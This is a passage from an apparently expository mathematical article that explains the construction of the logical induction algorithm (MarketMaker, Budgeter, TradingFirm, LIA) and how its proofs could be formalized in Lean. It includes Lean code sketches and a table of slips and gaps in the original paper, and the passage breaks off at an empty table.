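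If a trader orders 0.6 − p shares at price p, then fix(p) = p + 0.6 − p = 0.6 for every p. The only price that fix leaves unchanged is therefore 0.6, where the trader orders nothing. If a trader always buys one share, p + 1 is at least 1, so fix(p) is always 1. At that price the trader still buys, but breaks even if φ is true and loses a dollar if φ is false.

The discontinuous trader discussed earlier buys one share when the price is below 0.5 and sells one otherwise. For this trader, fix(p) is 1 when p is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so no price satisfies fix(p) = p.

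If the order is continuous, fix leaves some price unchanged. The difference fix(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so by the intermediate value theorem it equals 0 for some p in [0, 1]. Topospaces' *Brouwer fixed-point theorem* describes this as the usual proof of the theorem's one-dimensional case.

Online commenters on logical induction pointed to an older method, defensive forecasting, that sets probabilities in much the same way. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer introduced it in 2005 as a game about a series of yes-or-no events, such as whether it rains each day. In each round, a sceptic announces a continuous function S, which gives the size and direction of a bet for every possible forecast. The forecaster then announces a probability p. The outcome y is either 1 or 0, and the sceptic gains S(p) · (y − p). If S is zero at some probability, the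 forecaster announces that probability. If S is positive everywhere, the forecaster announces 1, and if S is negative everywhere, the forecaster announces 0. The sceptic's capital therefore never grows.

This is useful because the forecaster can imagine a sceptic of any kind. One kind uses a betting strategy that would earn unlimited profits if the forecasts were badly calibrated, for instance if it rained on only half of the days given an 80% chance. If that sceptic can't make any profit, the forecasts must be well calibrated. Logical induction uses the same method, but its traders can hold shares in many sentences at once, and some of those sentences may never be settled.

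### Brouwer's theorem and the Fixed Point Lemma

With several sentences, each order may depend on all the prices, so changing one price to stop a trade in φ can start a trade in ψ. A list of k prices is a point in the cube [0, 1]ᵏ, which is a line segment when k = 1 and a square when k = 2. By Brouwer's fixed point theorem, every continuous function from such a cube to itself sends some point to itself, called a fixed point. For example, if a crumpled sheet of paper lies on top of an identical flat sheet, with nothing sticking out over the edge, some point of the crumpled sheet is directly above the same point on the flat sheet.

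The theorem holds for more shapes than cubes. Lean's *Brouwer fixed-point theorem*, an entry in a collection of challenge problems for theorem provers, covers any nonempty subset of d-dimensional space that is compact (closed and bounded) and convex (containing the straight line between any two of its points). Convexity rules out shapes such as a circle without its interior, where a quarter turn moves every point.

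To apply the theorem, let T be the trader's strategy for the day and S′ the finite set of sentences it trades. Write T[φ](V) for the number of shares of φ that the trader orders at prices V, with the prices of earlier days already filled in. Sentences outside S′ get the price 0. For each φ in S′, the adjustment rule becomes

fix(V)(φ) = max(0, min(1, V(φ) + T[φ](V))).

This function sends the cube of prices to itself. It is continuous because the orders are expressible features, which are continuous, and because addition, maximum and minimum preserve continuity. Brouwer's theorem therefore gives a V with fix(V) = V. As in the one-sentence case, at these prices the trader buys a sentence only if its price is 1 and sells a sentence only if its price is 0.

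In a world W, each share of φ costs V(φ) and pays W(φ), so the whole trade is worth

W(T) = Σ T[φ](V) · (W(φ) − V(φ)),

where the sum runs over the sentences in S′. If the trader buys φ, the first factor is positive and the second is W(φ) − 1, which is at most 0. If the trader sells φ, the first factor is negative and the second is W(φ) − 0, which is at least 0. No term is positive, so the trade gains nothing in any world. That is the Fixed Point Lemma.

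"Any world" includes truth assignments that break the rules of logic, such as one that makes both φ and "not φ" true. MarketMaker can therefore set prices without using the deductive process. It also has no mathematical knowledge, so everything a logical inductor learns has to come from the traders it guards against. For example, MarketMaker gives "1+1=2" a price of 0 if the trader does not trade on that sentence.

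Economists use a similar map to prove that markets have equilibrium prices. In University of Basel lecture notes, the map adds each good's excess demand, if positive, to its price and then divides all the prices by their total. At a fixed point, no good is in excess demand. Economists can rescale prices this way because only the relative prices of goods matter. The price of a sentence is a probability, so Garrabrant and colleagues instead set any price below 0 to 0 and any price above 1 to 1.

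Brouwer's theorem does not provide a way to find the fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly may not reach one. For example, the earlier trader buys the cheaper of φ and "not not φ" and sells the other, in amounts equal to the gap between their prices. If the prices are a and b, the map sends (a, b) to (b, a). Starting from 40 and 55 cents, it swaps the two prices forever, although every pair of equal prices is a fixed point. Mathlib already contains Banach's fixed point theorem, under which repetition does converge, but only for maps that bring points closer together by at least a fixed ratio. It does not apply here because swapping the prices leaves the distance between points unchanged.

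### MarketMaker

The prices in the lemma may be irrational, but market prices must be rational, so MarketMaker lets the trader gain a little. On day n, it goes through the lists of rational prices in a fixed order and returns the first list at which the day's trade gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world.

The trader who always buys one share of φ at price p gains 1 − p if φ is true. On day 3 the limit on gains is 1/8, so MarketMaker can return any price of at least 0.875, and the order of its search determines which one. For the trader who orders 0.6 − p shares, any price from 0.40 to 0.76 is allowed on day 3. By day 10 the limit is 1/1024, and the price must lie between about 0.5976 and 0.6016.

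MarketMaker can test each candidate in finite time. The value of a trade depends only on the truth values of the sentences in S′. If S′ contains k sentences, there are 2ᵏ cases, and each requires only evaluating some formulas at rational prices, which a program can do exactly.

The Fixed Point Lemma implies that the search ends. For a fixed assignment of truth values, the trader's gain is a continuous function of the prices. The largest gain over all 2ᵏ assignments is the maximum of finitely many continuous functions, so it is continuous too. At the prices given by the lemma, this largest gain is at most 0, so it stays below 2⁻ⁿ at all prices close enough to them. Some of these nearby prices are rational, and the search eventually reaches one of them unless it has already stopped.

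Now let MarketMaker set prices against the same trader every day. After n days the trader's net worth in any world is at most

1/2 + 1/4 + ... + 1/2ⁿ = 1 − 1/2ⁿ,

which is less than $1. The trader does not exploit the market, since exploitation requires a net worth without an upper bound. A constant limit of one cent a day would not have been enough, because those cents could add up to any amount. If MarketMaker always charged the constant buyer the lowest permitted price, the buyer would pay 50, 75 and 87.5 cents on the first three days. If φ is true, the total gain stays below a dollar forever. If φ is false, the buyer soon loses nearly a dollar a day.

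This argument depends on the trader's continuity, not on its running time. The discontinuous trader can gain 50 cents at a price of 0.5 and more at any other price. The limit on day 1 is 50 cents, so only a price of 0.5 passes. From day 2 on, the limit is lower, so no price passes and MarketMaker would search forever.

### Where to find a checked proof of Brouwer's theorem

Anyone mechanizing the lemma would want to import Brouwer's theorem instead of proving it. John Harrison formalized it in HOL Light, as *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) records, and Robert Himmelmann translated Harrison's proof for Isabelle. Both systems state the theorem for nonempty compact convex sets, so it applies directly to the cube of prices. Harrison's proof uses combinatorial lemmas that Harold Kuhn published in 1960. A comment in Isabelle's *Brouwer's Fixed Point Theorem* mentions a "big advantage" of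 Kuhn's proof over the usual one from Sperner's lemma, but the same comment in Isabelle's *Brouwer Fixpoint* calls the script "quite messy". Lean's list of earlier formalizations includes one in Rocq, under its old name, Coq, but doesn't give the form of the theorem.

Brendan Seamas Murphy proved Brouwer's fixed-point theorem in Lean 3, the previous version of the language, using homology, a branch of algebra that detects holes in shapes. If a ball had a continuous map to itself without a fixed point, one could use the map to push the whole ball onto its surface while leaving the surface in place, which is impossible by homology. In 2024 metakuntyyy asked about moving the proof to Lean 4 in the Lean forum thread *Brouwer's theorem*, but the latest code no longer compiled. It included about ten thousand lines copied from another project, and Mathlib had since rebuilt its homological algebra.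 Johan Commelin and Joël Riou advised writing a new proof, with the old one as a detailed plan.

Lyu and Li (2026), in *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, give a Lean 4 proof that avoids homology. They start with a continuous map f from a simplex to itself, where the simplex is the set of all lists of n nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. They take the grid of points in the simplex whose coordinates are multiples of 1/l, and label each grid point with a coordinate that f does not decrease. Such a coordinate always exists because the coordinates add up to 1 both before and after f is applied.

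A combinatorial theorem by the economist Herbert Scarf then gives a cluster of grid points with different labels. Within the cluster, each coordinate varies by less than 2(n + 1)/l, and every coordinate not among the labels is below (n + 1)/l. The proof of Scarf's theorem is a counting argument about "rooms" and "doors". Each inner door belongs to two rooms and each outer door to one, so the number of rooms of the wanted kind is odd, which means there is at least one.

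As the grid gets finer, the clusters shrink, and some sequence of them converges to a single point z. At z, every unlabelled coordinate is 0, and f does not decrease any labelled coordinate. Since the coordinates of z and f(z) both add up to 1, f(z) must equal z.

A price p corresponds to the pair (p, 1 − p), a point of the simplex with n = 2. A list of k prices is therefore a point in a product of k such simplices, and Lyu and Li prove Brouwer's theorem for products as well. They embed the product in one large simplex. Here, the map embed divides each of the k pairs by k and joins them into a list of 2k numbers. The map project goes back by rescaling each pair to add up to 1. Rescaling fails if both numbers in a pair are 0, so project first pushes such points towards the centre. Projecting an embedded point gives the original point back. If z is a fixed point of the combined map "project,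 then f, then embed", then y = project(z) is a fixed point of f, because z = embed(f(y)) and projecting both sides gives y = f(y).

The development has 4,768 lines. About 4,200 concern Brouwer's theorem, and the other 584 use it to prove John Nash's theorem that every finite game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which players may choose at random. That proof resembles the proof of the Fixed Point Lemma. Its map adds each strategy's possible gain to its probability and rescales. Lyu and Li prove the map continuous by following its formula through sums, products, maxima and safe divisions, which are almost exactly the operations in an expressible feature. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Nash Equilibria for Finite Games in Isabelle/HOL*, derive the same result from Isabelle's version of Brouwer's theorem. With Brouwer's theorem imported, proving the Fixed Point Lemma would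 probably also take hundreds of lines.

Mathlib may soon make the import easier. According to Lean's *Schauder fixed-point theorem* (2026), parts of Sperner's lemma were already in the library and someone had submitted Brouwer's theorem for inclusion. Schauder's theorem extends Brouwer's to infinite-dimensional spaces, and four users solved Lean's challenge to prove it with AI provers between 26 May and 1 June 2026. The theorem they proved is also convenient here because it applies to any complete normed space, including the functions from a finite set of sentences to the real numbers. Lean's challenge version of Brouwer's theorem concerns points with numbered coordinates, so a user would first have to number the sentences.

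Another checked theorem, the Poincaré–Miranda theorem, applies directly to the price cube. In *Reminder*, replying to Wheeler (2020), Thomas Brendan Leahy announced a proof of it in Metamath, another proof assistant. By this theorem, k continuous functions on the cube are all 0 at some common point if, for each i, the i-th function is at most 0 wherever the i-th coordinate is 0 and at least 0 wherever that coordinate is 1. The differences V(φ) − fix(V)(φ) satisfy these conditions because fix(V)(φ) stays between 0 and 1, and their common zero is the fixed point that the lemma needs.

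For a market in a single sentence, the intermediate value theorem is enough. Radboud University's *Formalizing 100 Theorems* lists checked proofs of it in Lean, HOL Light, Isabelle and Rocq, among others. A mechanization could begin with single-sentence markets, using defensive forecasting as a test case.

### From a search to a function

Testing a candidate is simpler in Lean than the paper's argument suggests. Garrabrant and colleagues check 2ᵏ worlds, but because every truth assignment counts as a world here, the trader's largest possible gain can be computed one sentence at a time. If the trader orders x shares of φ at price p, the gain is x(1 − p) if φ is true and −xp if φ is false. The largest possible gain is the sum, over all the sentences traded, of the larger of these two values.

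```lean
def bestGain (orders : List (ℚ × ℚ)) : ℚ :=
  (orders.map fun (x, p) =>
    max (x * (1 - p)) (-(x * p))).sum
```

Each entry in the list holds the number of shares and the price for one sentence. For the constant buyer at a price of 7/8, the list is [(1, 7/8)] and the result is 1/8. No sentence may appear twice. A trader who buys one share of φ and sells another at the same price gains nothing, but with two entries the function would count φ as true for the first and false for the second. To prove the function correct, a user would show that no world gives the trader more than bestGain, and that the world in which each sentence is true if the trader buys it and false otherwise gives exactly that much.

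The written proof has a small gap here. By definition, MarketMaker gives nonzero prices only to sentences that the trader trades, but the proof searches through all belief states (finite lists of sentences and prices) and tests only the limit on gains. A formal version would search only through prices for the traded sentences. The Fixed Point Lemma guarantees that this smaller search also succeeds.

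The larger difficulty is that the program sets no limit on the length of the search. Lean normally requires a proof that a recursive definition terminates. For searches, Mathlib provides Nat.find, which takes a test on natural numbers and a proof that some number passes, and returns the smallest one that does. After numbering the candidate price lists, a user could define MarketMaker with Nat.find and supply the argument from Brouwer's theorem as the proof. The proof can be non-constructive because the program never runs it and only tests the candidates in order.

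This gives a function that Lean can execute, but not yet a proof that it meets Mathlib's definition of computability. That definition starts from a few basic functions and allows composition, recursion and unbounded search. The search may run forever, so in general it gives a partial function, which may lack a value for some inputs. To show that MarketMaker is a total computable function, a user would first prove that the test on candidates is computable. They would then apply Mathlib's theorem that searching with a computable test gives a partial computable function, and use the Fixed Point Lemma to show that this function has a value for every input.

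Most of the work would go into the test. Mathlib's definition ultimately concerns functions on natural numbers, so trading formulas, sentences and price lists all need numerical codes. The user would then have to prove that a program can decode a formula, find the sentences in it and evaluate it with exact fractions. "Logical Induction" covers all this by observing that each step is a finite computation.

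### Would an approximate fixed point be easier?

MarketMaker does not need an exact fixed point, so the proof could perhaps do without one. Suppose that at some prices the adjustment rule moves no price by more than δ, and that the trader never orders more than B shares of any sentence, where B is at least 1. If the trader buys x shares of φ at price p, the rule raises the price by the smaller of x and 1 − p, so that smaller value is at most δ. The larger is at most B. If φ is true, the trader gains x(1 − p), which is therefore at most δB. The same bound holds for a sale, with p in place of 1 − p. Over k sentences the total gain is at most kδB, so prices with δ = 2⁻ⁿ/(kB) are good enough for day n.

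Game theorists often make the same substitution. According to Weizmann Institute lecture notes, approximate solutions in rational numbers suit standard models of computation better than exact ones. The notes define an ε-Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain more than ε by switching to another.

Sperner's lemma is a standard way to find approximate fixed points. It applies to a simplex with n + 1 corners that is divided into small simplices, with every vertex given one of n + 1 colours. In the version in Charles University's *Topological methods in combinatorics* (2024), the corners all have different colours, and each vertex on a face has the colour of one of that face's corners. Under these conditions, some small simplex has a vertex of every colour.

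The lemma is almost obvious for one price. If a trader orders 0.6 − p shares at price p, we can mark each of the prices 0, 1/8, 2/8, ..., 1 "up" or "down" according to the direction in which the rule moves it. The first mark is "up" and the last is "down", so two neighbouring prices must have different marks. Here those prices are 0.5 and 0.625, and either would pass on day 3.

Repeating this on finer and finer grids and taking a limit gives an exact fixed point, as in Trinity College Dublin's *Lecture 12*. An approximate version would stop at a single grid, but it would need an explicit bound on how fast the trader's orders can change between neighbouring grid points. A program can compute such bounds from the formula for the orders. A sentence's price changes at rate 1 with respect to itself, the rates for the terms of a sum are added, and safe division never increases the rate. A product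 also requires bounds on the sizes of its two factors, which Garrabrant and colleagues show how to compute elsewhere in the construction.

These bounds would remove the unbounded search. Suppose that changing every price by at most d changes the trader's best-case gain by at most Ld. A grid with spacing 1/m has a point within 1/(2m) of the exact fixed point in every coordinate, and the gain there is at most L/(2m). If m is at least 2ⁿ⁻¹L, that grid point passes MarketMaker's test on day n, so MarketMaker only has to check (m + 1)ᵏ candidates. For the trader who orders 0.6 − p shares, L is 1.6, and on day 3 a grid of eight prices (m = 7) is enough. Ten sentences and a spacing of 1/1000 would give about 10³⁰ candidates, but nobody intends to run the program. A search of known length makes it easier to prove that MarketMaker is total and computable.

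This bounded search works equally well if the exact fixed point comes from an imported version of Brouwer's theorem. Deriving everything from a combinatorial lemma instead would save little. In Lyu and Li's development, Scarf's combinatorial theorem takes 2,600 lines, while the file that builds the grids and takes the limit has only 794. An approximate proof would still need the combinatorial theorem and would replace only some of the smaller file with estimates. In the post announcing the work, *Formalization of Brouwer's Fixed point Theorem*, Lyu (2025) called the proof of Brouwer's theorem constructive. The word fits the finite part better than the last step, which picks out a convergent subsequence without giving a program to compute it.

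The combinatorial proof could still help someone who wanted a faster MarketMaker. A related Lean package in Reservoir, Lean's package index, contains a theorem that constructs a complete run of Scarf's algorithm. The algorithm enters through an outside door and moves from room to room until it reaches a room of the required kind, so it doesn't have to test every point of the grid.

Ivanov (2009), in *Sperner’s lemma, Brouwer’s fixed-point theorem, and cohomology*, questions whether the proof by Sperner's lemma is independent of algebraic topology. In practice, though, a proof assistant can check the combinatorial proofs without a homology library. Since several systems now have Brouwer's full theorem, the simplest plan is to import it and use explicit bounds only to limit the search.

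## Combining all traders into one, and the finished algorithm

MarketMaker protects the reasoner from a single trader, but a logical inductor has to withstand every efficiently computable trader, and there are infinitely many. Garrabrant and colleagues merge them all into one large trader, TradingFirm, and use MarketMaker to set prices against it. For this to work, TradingFirm must exploit any market that one of its members exploits.

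The firm can't just add up its members' orders. In the earlier market that always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, the trader who buys a share a day exploits the market. But if another trader sells three shares a day, together they sell a net two shares a day and lose a dollar a day. Giving each trader a fixed weight doesn't help, because a bad trader's losses can grow until they outweigh a good trader's profits. The firm therefore needs a subroutine, called Budgeter, to limit what each member can lose.

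### Budgeter

Budgeter takes a trader and a budget of b dollars, where b is a positive whole number. It produces a copy of the trader with smaller orders, whose net worth never falls below −b in any plausible world. On day n, it considers two amounts for each plausible world W:

money(W) = b + W(T₁(P) + ... + Tₙ₋₁(P))

loss(W) = −W(Tₙ)

The first is what the trader has left of its budget after its earlier trades, and the second is what today's order would lose. If the loss is greater than the money, the order has to shrink to money(W)/loss(W) of its size. Otherwise it can stay as it is. One formula covers both cases:

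1 / max(1, loss(W)/money(W)).

Budgeter calculates this factor for every plausible world and multiplies the whole order by the smallest factor. Here is an example with a budget of $2 and three plausible worlds.

| World | Net worth so far | Money left | Effect of today's full order | Factor | Net worth after the reduced order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −$1 | $1 | loses $3 | 1/3 | −$2.00 |
| B | $2 | $4 | loses $5 | 4/5 | $0.33 |
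| C | $0 | $2 | gains $2 | 1 | $0.67 |

World A has the smallest factor, so the trader places a third of its order. In *Logical inductor construction*, a set of reader's notes on the paper, IssaRice uses an example to explain why the worst world sets the fraction. A buyer with $10 hears from Alice that a purchase will lose $30 and from Bob that it will lose $50. One of them is right, but the buyer can't tell which. Buying 10/50 of the planned amount loses $10 if Bob is right and $6 if Alice is, so the buyer stays within budget either way.

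By day n the earlier prices are known, so money(W) is a number. The loss depends on today's prices, which MarketMaker has not yet set, so Budgeter has to return a formula. Safe division and minimum are enough to write it, and expressible features allow both. As in MarketMaker's test, there are only finitely many cases to compare.

Budgeter also has a stopping rule. The copy orders nothing if, on any earlier day, the original trader's net worth was −b or less in a world that was plausible that day. IssaRice wonders whether this rule ever takes effect. It does in the example above, where the full order would leave the original trader at −$4 in world A. The copy stops trading for good the next day, even if the deductive process later rules out world A. The rule also keeps money(W) positive, so the division makes sense.

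The calculation for given prices is short in Lean:

```lean
def cut (worlds : List (ℚ × ℚ)) : ℚ :=
  (worlds.map fun (money, loss) =>
    1 / max 1 (loss / money)).foldl min 1
```

For the three worlds in the table, the list is [(1, 3), (4, 5), (2, −2)] and the result is 1/3. The search for the smallest factor starts from 1. No factor is greater than 1, so this doesn't affect the result when there is at least one plausible world. With no plausible worlds, the result is 1 and the order goes through unchanged, so Budgeter has a definite value even when the deductive process contradicts itself.

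### Why the copy stays within its budget

Garrabrant and colleagues prove three properties of Budgeter.

1. If the original trader's net worth stays above −b in every plausible world up to and including day n, the copy places the same order as the original on day n.
2. The copy's net worth is at least −b in every plausible world on every day.
3. If the original trader exploits the market, so does its copy for some budget b.

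Property 1 holds because a trader that stays above −b after today's trade loses less today than it has left, so every factor is 1.

For property 2, take any day n and any world W plausible on that day. If the stopping rule does not apply, the original trader was above −b in every plausible world on every earlier day. By property 1, the copy has therefore made the same trades, and its net worth in W is money(W) − b. If today's order gains money in W, the reduced order can't lose any. If today's order loses money in W, Budgeter has multiplied it by at most money(W)/loss(W), so the copy loses at most money(W) and is left with at least −b.

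If the stopping rule does apply, let m be the first day on which the original trader's net worth was −b or less in some plausible world. The copy has not traded after day m, so its net worth in W is the same as it was then. W was already plausible on day m, because the set of plausible worlds never grows. The stopping rule did not yet apply that day, so by the previous argument the copy's net worth in W was at least −b.

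The printed proof instead assumes that the copy breaks its budget, takes the first day this happens, and derives a contradiction. IssaRice calls it "a horrid thing" and suggests that a simple induction might work. The direct argument above doesn't need induction and would probably be easier to write in Lean.

Property 3 follows from property 1. If a trader exploits the market, its plausible net worth always stays above −b for some whole number b. The copy with budget b then makes exactly the same trades as the original.

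### TradingFirm

Suppose a program lists traders one after another, including every efficient trader. Nobody can tell in advance which of them will do well or how much a successful one will need to risk. TradingFirm therefore includes one copy of each listed trader for each budget.

Trader k joins the firm on day k, and the firm ignores any orders it would have placed before that. Let Bₙ(k, b) be the day-n order of its copy with budget b. The firm's order is

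Fₙ = Σₖ Σ_b 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ · Bₙ(k, b),

where k and b both run through 1, 2, 3, ....

Traders have to wait before they start trading, so that at most n of them are active on day n. IssaRice asks why this is necessary, since traders later in the list already have less weight. Without the wait, infinitely many traders would place orders on day 1, perhaps in infinitely many sentences, and no program could add them all up.

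Each active trader still has infinitely many copies, but all those with large enough budgets place the same order. To find out how large is enough, a program needs a limit on the size of the trader's orders at any prices. It can compute one from the formulas, using the type of expressions defined earlier:

```lean
def Feature.bound {S : Type} : Feature S → ℚ
  | .price _ _ => 1
  | .const q => |q|
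  | .add a b => a.bound + b.bound
  | .mul a b => a.bound * b.bound
  | .larger a b => max a.bound b.bound
  | .safeInv _ => 1
```

A price is at most 1, and so is the result of a safe division. The other lines combine the bounds for the parts of an expression.

For each active trader, the program adds up the bounds for all its orders so far, including today's. It then chooses a whole number M greater than all these totals. A share can lose at most $1, so none of these traders can have lost M dollars. By property 1, Budgeter leaves their orders unchanged if the budget is greater than M. The copies of trader k with such budgets have a combined weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᴹ, so the firm's order becomes

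Fₙ = Σₖ ( Σ_b 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ · Bₙ(k, b) + 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᴹ · Tₙ(k) ),

where k now runs from 1 to n, b runs from 1 to M, and Tₙ(k) is the original order of trader k. If M is 3, for example, the copies of trader 1 with budgets of $1, $2 and $3 have weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. A single term with weight 1/16 replaces all the rest.

The weights also limit the firm's losses. A copy with budget b loses at most b dollars, so all the copies together lose at most

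Σₖ Σ_b 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ · b = (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...) · (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + ...) = 1 · 2 = 2 dollars.

Now suppose that trader k exploits the market. Ignoring its orders before day k changes its net worth by a limited amount, so it still exploits the market. By property 3, its copy with some budget b does too. The other copies lose at most $2 between them, so in every plausible world

firm's net worth ≥ 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ · (this copy's net worth) − 2.

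The copy's plausible net worth has no upper limit, so the firm's has none either. The firm also never loses more than $2, so it exploits the market.

### LIA

The finished algorithm, LIA, alternates between the two programs. On day n, TradingFirm reads the prices of days 1 to n − 1 and produces an order, and MarketMaker then sets the day's prices against that order:

LIAₙ = MarketMakerₙ(TradingFirmₙ(LIA₁, ..., LIAₙ₋₁), LIA₁, ..., LIAₙ₋₁).

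The main theorem is that LIA is a logical inductor. If an efficient trader exploited it, TradingFirm would exploit it too. But MarketMaker limits the firm's gain to 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, so the firm's net worth always stays below $1. Therefore neither the firm nor any efficient trader can exploit LIA. MarketMaker can limit the firm's gains even though the firm is far from efficient, because it works against any trader whose orders are continuous.

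Suppose trader 1 buys one share of an undecided sentence φ every day, trader 2 sells one every day, and nobody else trades. Suppose also that MarketMaker always tries a price of 0 first.

On day 1 only trader 1 is active. Its copies have a total weight of 1/2, so the firm buys half a share. The firm can gain at most 50 cents, which is the limit for day 1, so MarketMaker sets the price at 0. On day 2, trader 2 joins with a total weight of 1/4, and the firm buys 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 of a share. It can gain at most 25 cents, which is the limit for day 2, and the price stays at 0.

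Trader 2 has now sold a share for nothing, so it has lost $1 in worlds where φ is true. Its copy with a budget of $1 stops trading, which halves trader 2's weight to 1/8. On day 3 the firm buys 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8 of a share. At a price of p, it gains 3/8 · (1 − p) if φ is true. MarketMaker has to keep this gain within the day's limit of 1/8, so it must set a price of at least 2/3. If trader 2 had kept its full weight, a price of 1/2 would have been enough.

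The proof also gives an explicit limit on each trader's profits. The firm's net worth stays below $1 and the other copies lose at most $2, so the copy of trader k with budget b can never be ahead by more than 3 · 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. If trader 10 never loses as much as $5 after joining the firm, its profit from then on is at most 3 · 2¹⁵ = $98,304. LIA can therefore take much longer to learn a pattern if the trader who exploits it comes late in the list. LIA's running time also depends on how programs list the traders and the candidate prices, so Garrabrant and colleagues leave it unspecified.

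### What a proof assistant would reject

Lean would not accept the construction as printed. Some of the problems are slips, where a statement is false but its intended meaning is clear. Others are gaps, where the paper leaves out the argument for a true step.

| Place | Problem | Kind | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of Budgeter | The smallest factor is taken over a set of worlds that is empty as defined | Slip | Use truth values for finitely many sentences |
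| Lemma 5.2.2, part 2 | A sum of earlier trades runs to day n | Slip | End the sum at day n − 1 |
| Lemma 5.2.2, part 2 | The proof states a limit on losses in one world, then uses property 1, which needs it in all plausible worlds | Gap | The stopping rule gives the limit in all of them |
| Lemma 5.2.2, part 3 | The trader's net worth is "strictly bounded below by some integer b" | Slip | The bound is −b, with b positive |
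| Definition of TradingFirm | An equality proved for one price history is used for all | Gap | Prove it for every possible price on day n |
| Lemma 5.3.3 | Some copies of the paper add up Sₙ and Tₙ where they mean Sᵢ and Tᵢ | Slip | The current version has the correct indices |
| Lemma 5.3.3 | The proof rearranges an infinite sum without comment | Gap | Show that the sum converges, or use a finite one |

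The current version still contains all of these problems except the wrong indices in Lemma 5.3.3. Those indices made the formula count the trade of day n once for every day so far, instead of adding up the trades of different days. The wrong index in Lemma 5.2.2 makes an equation false, but the proof then uses the correct version. None of the problems affects the truth of the theorem.

The set in Budgeter's definition is empty because of how Garrabrant and colleagues try to make the calculation finite. They replace each world W with a simplified world W′, which agrees with W on the traded sentences and makes every other sentence false. They take the smallest factor over the simplified worlds that are propositionally consistent. But W′ makes both φ and "not φ" false whenever the trader has traded neither, so no simplified world is consistent. They clearly mean to take the smallest factor over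 the truth values that plausible worlds give to the traded sentences.

The paper's method for finding those truth values also needs a correction. It tries every assignment to the atoms in Dₙ, but a traded sentence may contain other atoms, so the truth table has to include those too. A user would then prove that every row that makes Dₙ true extends to a complete plausible world, for example by making all the remaining atoms false.

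The equality in TradingFirm's definition needs more care, because Garrabrant and colleagues state and prove Property 1 only for the prices that the market actually sets. TradingFirm must produce its order before the day's prices exist, and MarketMaker then tests the order at many candidate prices. One term can replace infinitely many copies only if their orders agree at every price that MarketMaker might consider, including the irrational ones that Brouwer's theorem may supply.

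The repair is to restate property 1 for the actual prices of days 1 to n − 1, followed by any prices on day n. The same proof works, and M was chosen as a limit for all prices. In Lean, the restated property should be that the two orders have equal values, since their formulas differ. Budgeter's still contains the reducing factor, even though that factor always equals 1.

The infinite sum appears when the proof compares the firm's net worth with that of one copy. The firm's net worth is a finite sum over days of infinite sums over copies, and the proof exchanges the two. Mathlib has theorems that allow this if the sums converge, which they do here because the weights shrink so fast. Alternatively, a user could choose one whole number N, at least as large as b and every M used so far, and group all the copies with budgets above N together for the whole period. The losses for each trader, before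 multiplying by 2⁻ᵏ, are then at most

1/2 + 2/4 + ... + N/2ᴺ + N/2ᴺ = 2 − 2/2ᴺ,

which is still less than 2. The whole argument then uses only finite sums.

The lemma about MarketMaker starts with a trader and constructs prices, and TradingFirm's orders depend on those prices. The last step, from MarketMaker to LIA, avoids circularity because each day's order uses only the prices of earlier days. The simplest way to formalize the lemma would be to state that if a sequence of prices satisfies MarketMaker's equation for a trader every day, that trader does not exploit those prices. LIA's prices satisfy the equation for TradingFirm by definition.

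### Prices that exist and prices that a program can find

Most of this proof does not involve computability. Its central part is an arithmetic lemma: if TradingFirm gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every plausible world on each day n, then no trader on its list exploits the market. The lemma depends on the properties of Budgeter and the sums of the weights, but not on Brouwer's theorem or even continuity.

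Adding Brouwer's theorem gives a weaker form of the main theorem. For any countable list of traders, there are daily prices that none of them exploits. The list must be countable, meaning that the traders can be numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., so that the proof can give them positive weights with a finite total. No program has to generate the list, and the traders don't have to be computable. Their orders can be any continuous functions of the prices, as long as each order involves finitely many sentences. The deductive process can be any growing sequence of sets of sentences. Prices can be real numbers, so the proof can use an exact fixed point each day instead of MarketMaker's search.

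Every efficient trader has a program, and one can number all programs, so this theorem already provides prices that no efficient trader exploits. Pricing every true sentence at $1 and every false one at $0 can leave the market open to exploitation. Suppose φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, ... are unrelated true atoms, and the deductive process lists φₙ on day 2n. A trader sells one share of φₙ for $1 on day n, and so can never lose money. On day 2m the process has listed only φ₁ to φₘ, so in some plausible world the next m sentences are all false and the trader is m dollars ahead. This gain grows without limit as m increases, so the trader exploits the market.

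The weaker theorem also covers lists of traders for which no program can compute the prices, such as the list of all computable traders, with no limit on their running time. Suppose a program did generate prices that none of these traders exploits, for a theory that can represent computable functions. One of the traders could run that program in advance to find today's price of χ, the sentence about its own price, and then place the same order as the earlier discontinuous trader. This order is continuous because it is a fixed number, and the trader exploits the market in the same way. The theorem's prices for this list are therefore uncomputable. LIA avoids the problem because its prices take too long for an efficient trader to calculate.

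The full theorem needs one program that generates the list of traders and another that generates the deductive process. The deductive process must produce finitely many sentences each day so that truth tables can identify the plausible worlds. Budgeter and TradingFirm have to produce written formulas, and MarketMaker has to find rational prices. A user would then prove that the complete recursion meets Mathlib's definition of a computable function. TradingFirm has no time limit, so its formulas can be as long as necessary, and it can write out any abbreviations used by the traders it combines. Those traders have a time limit, and the list must include every trader that meets it.

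## Polynomial-time traders inside a proof assistant

No program can decide which Turing machines run in polynomial time, so testing every machine and keeping the fast ones cannot produce a list of efficient traders. Garrabrant and colleagues instead use the standard trick of pairing every machine with every polynomial and stopping the machine once it has taken the number of steps the polynomial allows.

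### A list with a time limit

Let M be a Turing machine and f a polynomial. A program finds the order of the pair (M, f) on day n by running M on input n for at most f(n) steps. If M halts within that limit and outputs a valid order for day n, the pair places that order. Otherwise, it places none.

Suppose f(n) = n² + 10, and three machines each write the order "buy one share of φ". Machine A takes 3n + 5 steps on day n. Machine B counts to 2ⁿ first and takes 2ⁿ + 5 steps. Machine C works like A, but also runs the first n steps of another machine, Q, on a spare tape. If Q stops within those steps, C counts to 2ⁿ before it writes the order. Here are the running times if Q stops at its 1,000th step.

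| Day | Step limit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
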